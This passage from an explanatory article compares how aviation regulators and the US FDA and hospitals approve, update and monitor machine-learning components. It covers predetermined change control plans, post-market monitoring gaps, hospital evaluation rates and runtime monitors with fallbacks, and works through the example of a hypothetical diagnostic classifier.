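A domain derived from data shows where data are plentiful, but Christensen and colleagues warn that operation is not necessarily safe there. If pilots often flew in a dangerous condition, the domain would include that condition. Experts still have to review the domain, and the developers still have to bound the failure rate within it.

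### What the US regulator expects of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic software as a medical device. Manufacturers normally have to resubmit a device after a significant change, which discourages the frequent retuning that learned models need. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance, through an optional predetermined change control plan. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan describes the intended changes, gives a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the protocol can then make those changes without a new submission.

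The developers of the invented classifier could use a plan to reset its threshold for new scanners. The protocol might require 2,000 freshly labelled scans from each scanner and permit release only if the classifier makes at most 47 errors. This keeps the 95% upper bound on the error rate below the promised 3%. The plan should also specify what happens after a failed test, because trying several thresholds on the same scans would weaken the bound. Adding a new disease to the list of answers would probably change the device's intended use, which a plan can't cover.

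The FDA has been less definite about monitoring. In January 2025 draft guidance, it recommended that manufacturers describe how they will track a device's performance after release. In September 2025, it asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use, but set no new requirements.

Manufacturers already have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but this system is better at catching sudden faults than gradual decline. If the hypothetical classifier's error rate doubled, no single error would look different from before. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examines the FDA's reports on AI devices and concludes that the system is inadequate for judging the devices' safety and effectiveness.

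### What hospitals do

Much of the checking therefore falls to hospitals, and many do little of it. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. These figures would include hospitals that checked only once, before switching a model on, so the share that monitor models continuously may be lower.

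Individual services can do much better, as the two breast-screening services did when they quickly corrected their AI reader's high recall rate. But recalls are easy to count, whereas a hospital checking a sepsis model has to determine which patients had sepsis.

### Who sets the limit and who responds

Aviation authorities set stricter limits on failure rates when the outcome would be worse, with the strictest for catastrophic failures. The developer has to show that the aircraft's systems, including any monitor and fallback, together meet these limits. For diagnostic software, the FDA weighs each device's benefits against its risks, often by comparing it with a device already on the market, rather than applying a common limit on error rates. Hospitals then make some choices themselves, such as the alert threshold of a sepsis model.

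Under EASA's approach, much of the monitoring happens on board. The developer builds the monitor as part of the system, and the authority examines both before approval. In American medicine, the manufacturer watches for reportable incidents and the hospital decides how closely to follow performance. But the manufacturer may not learn the final diagnoses, and a single hospital may have too few cases of a rare disease to notice that the software is missing them.

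An alarm in flight requires a response within seconds. EASA anticipates in its guidance that the system will disable the learned component and switch to a recovery function, and in the German design a human pilot takes control. Torens and colleagues ask whether the component may be used again once conditions return to normal. Allowing this could make the system switch back and forth near a limit, but forbidding it would mean that one brief violation disables the component for the rest of the flight. False alarms are also disruptive. A monitor that rejected 41% of images, as the three runway monitors did together, would return the task to the pilot for much of the approach.

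A hospital usually has time to investigate before it changes a threshold, asks for a new version or turns the software off. But it also needs a fallback, because turning off the hypothetical classifier would give radiologists about 83 more hours of reading a day, at five minutes a scan.
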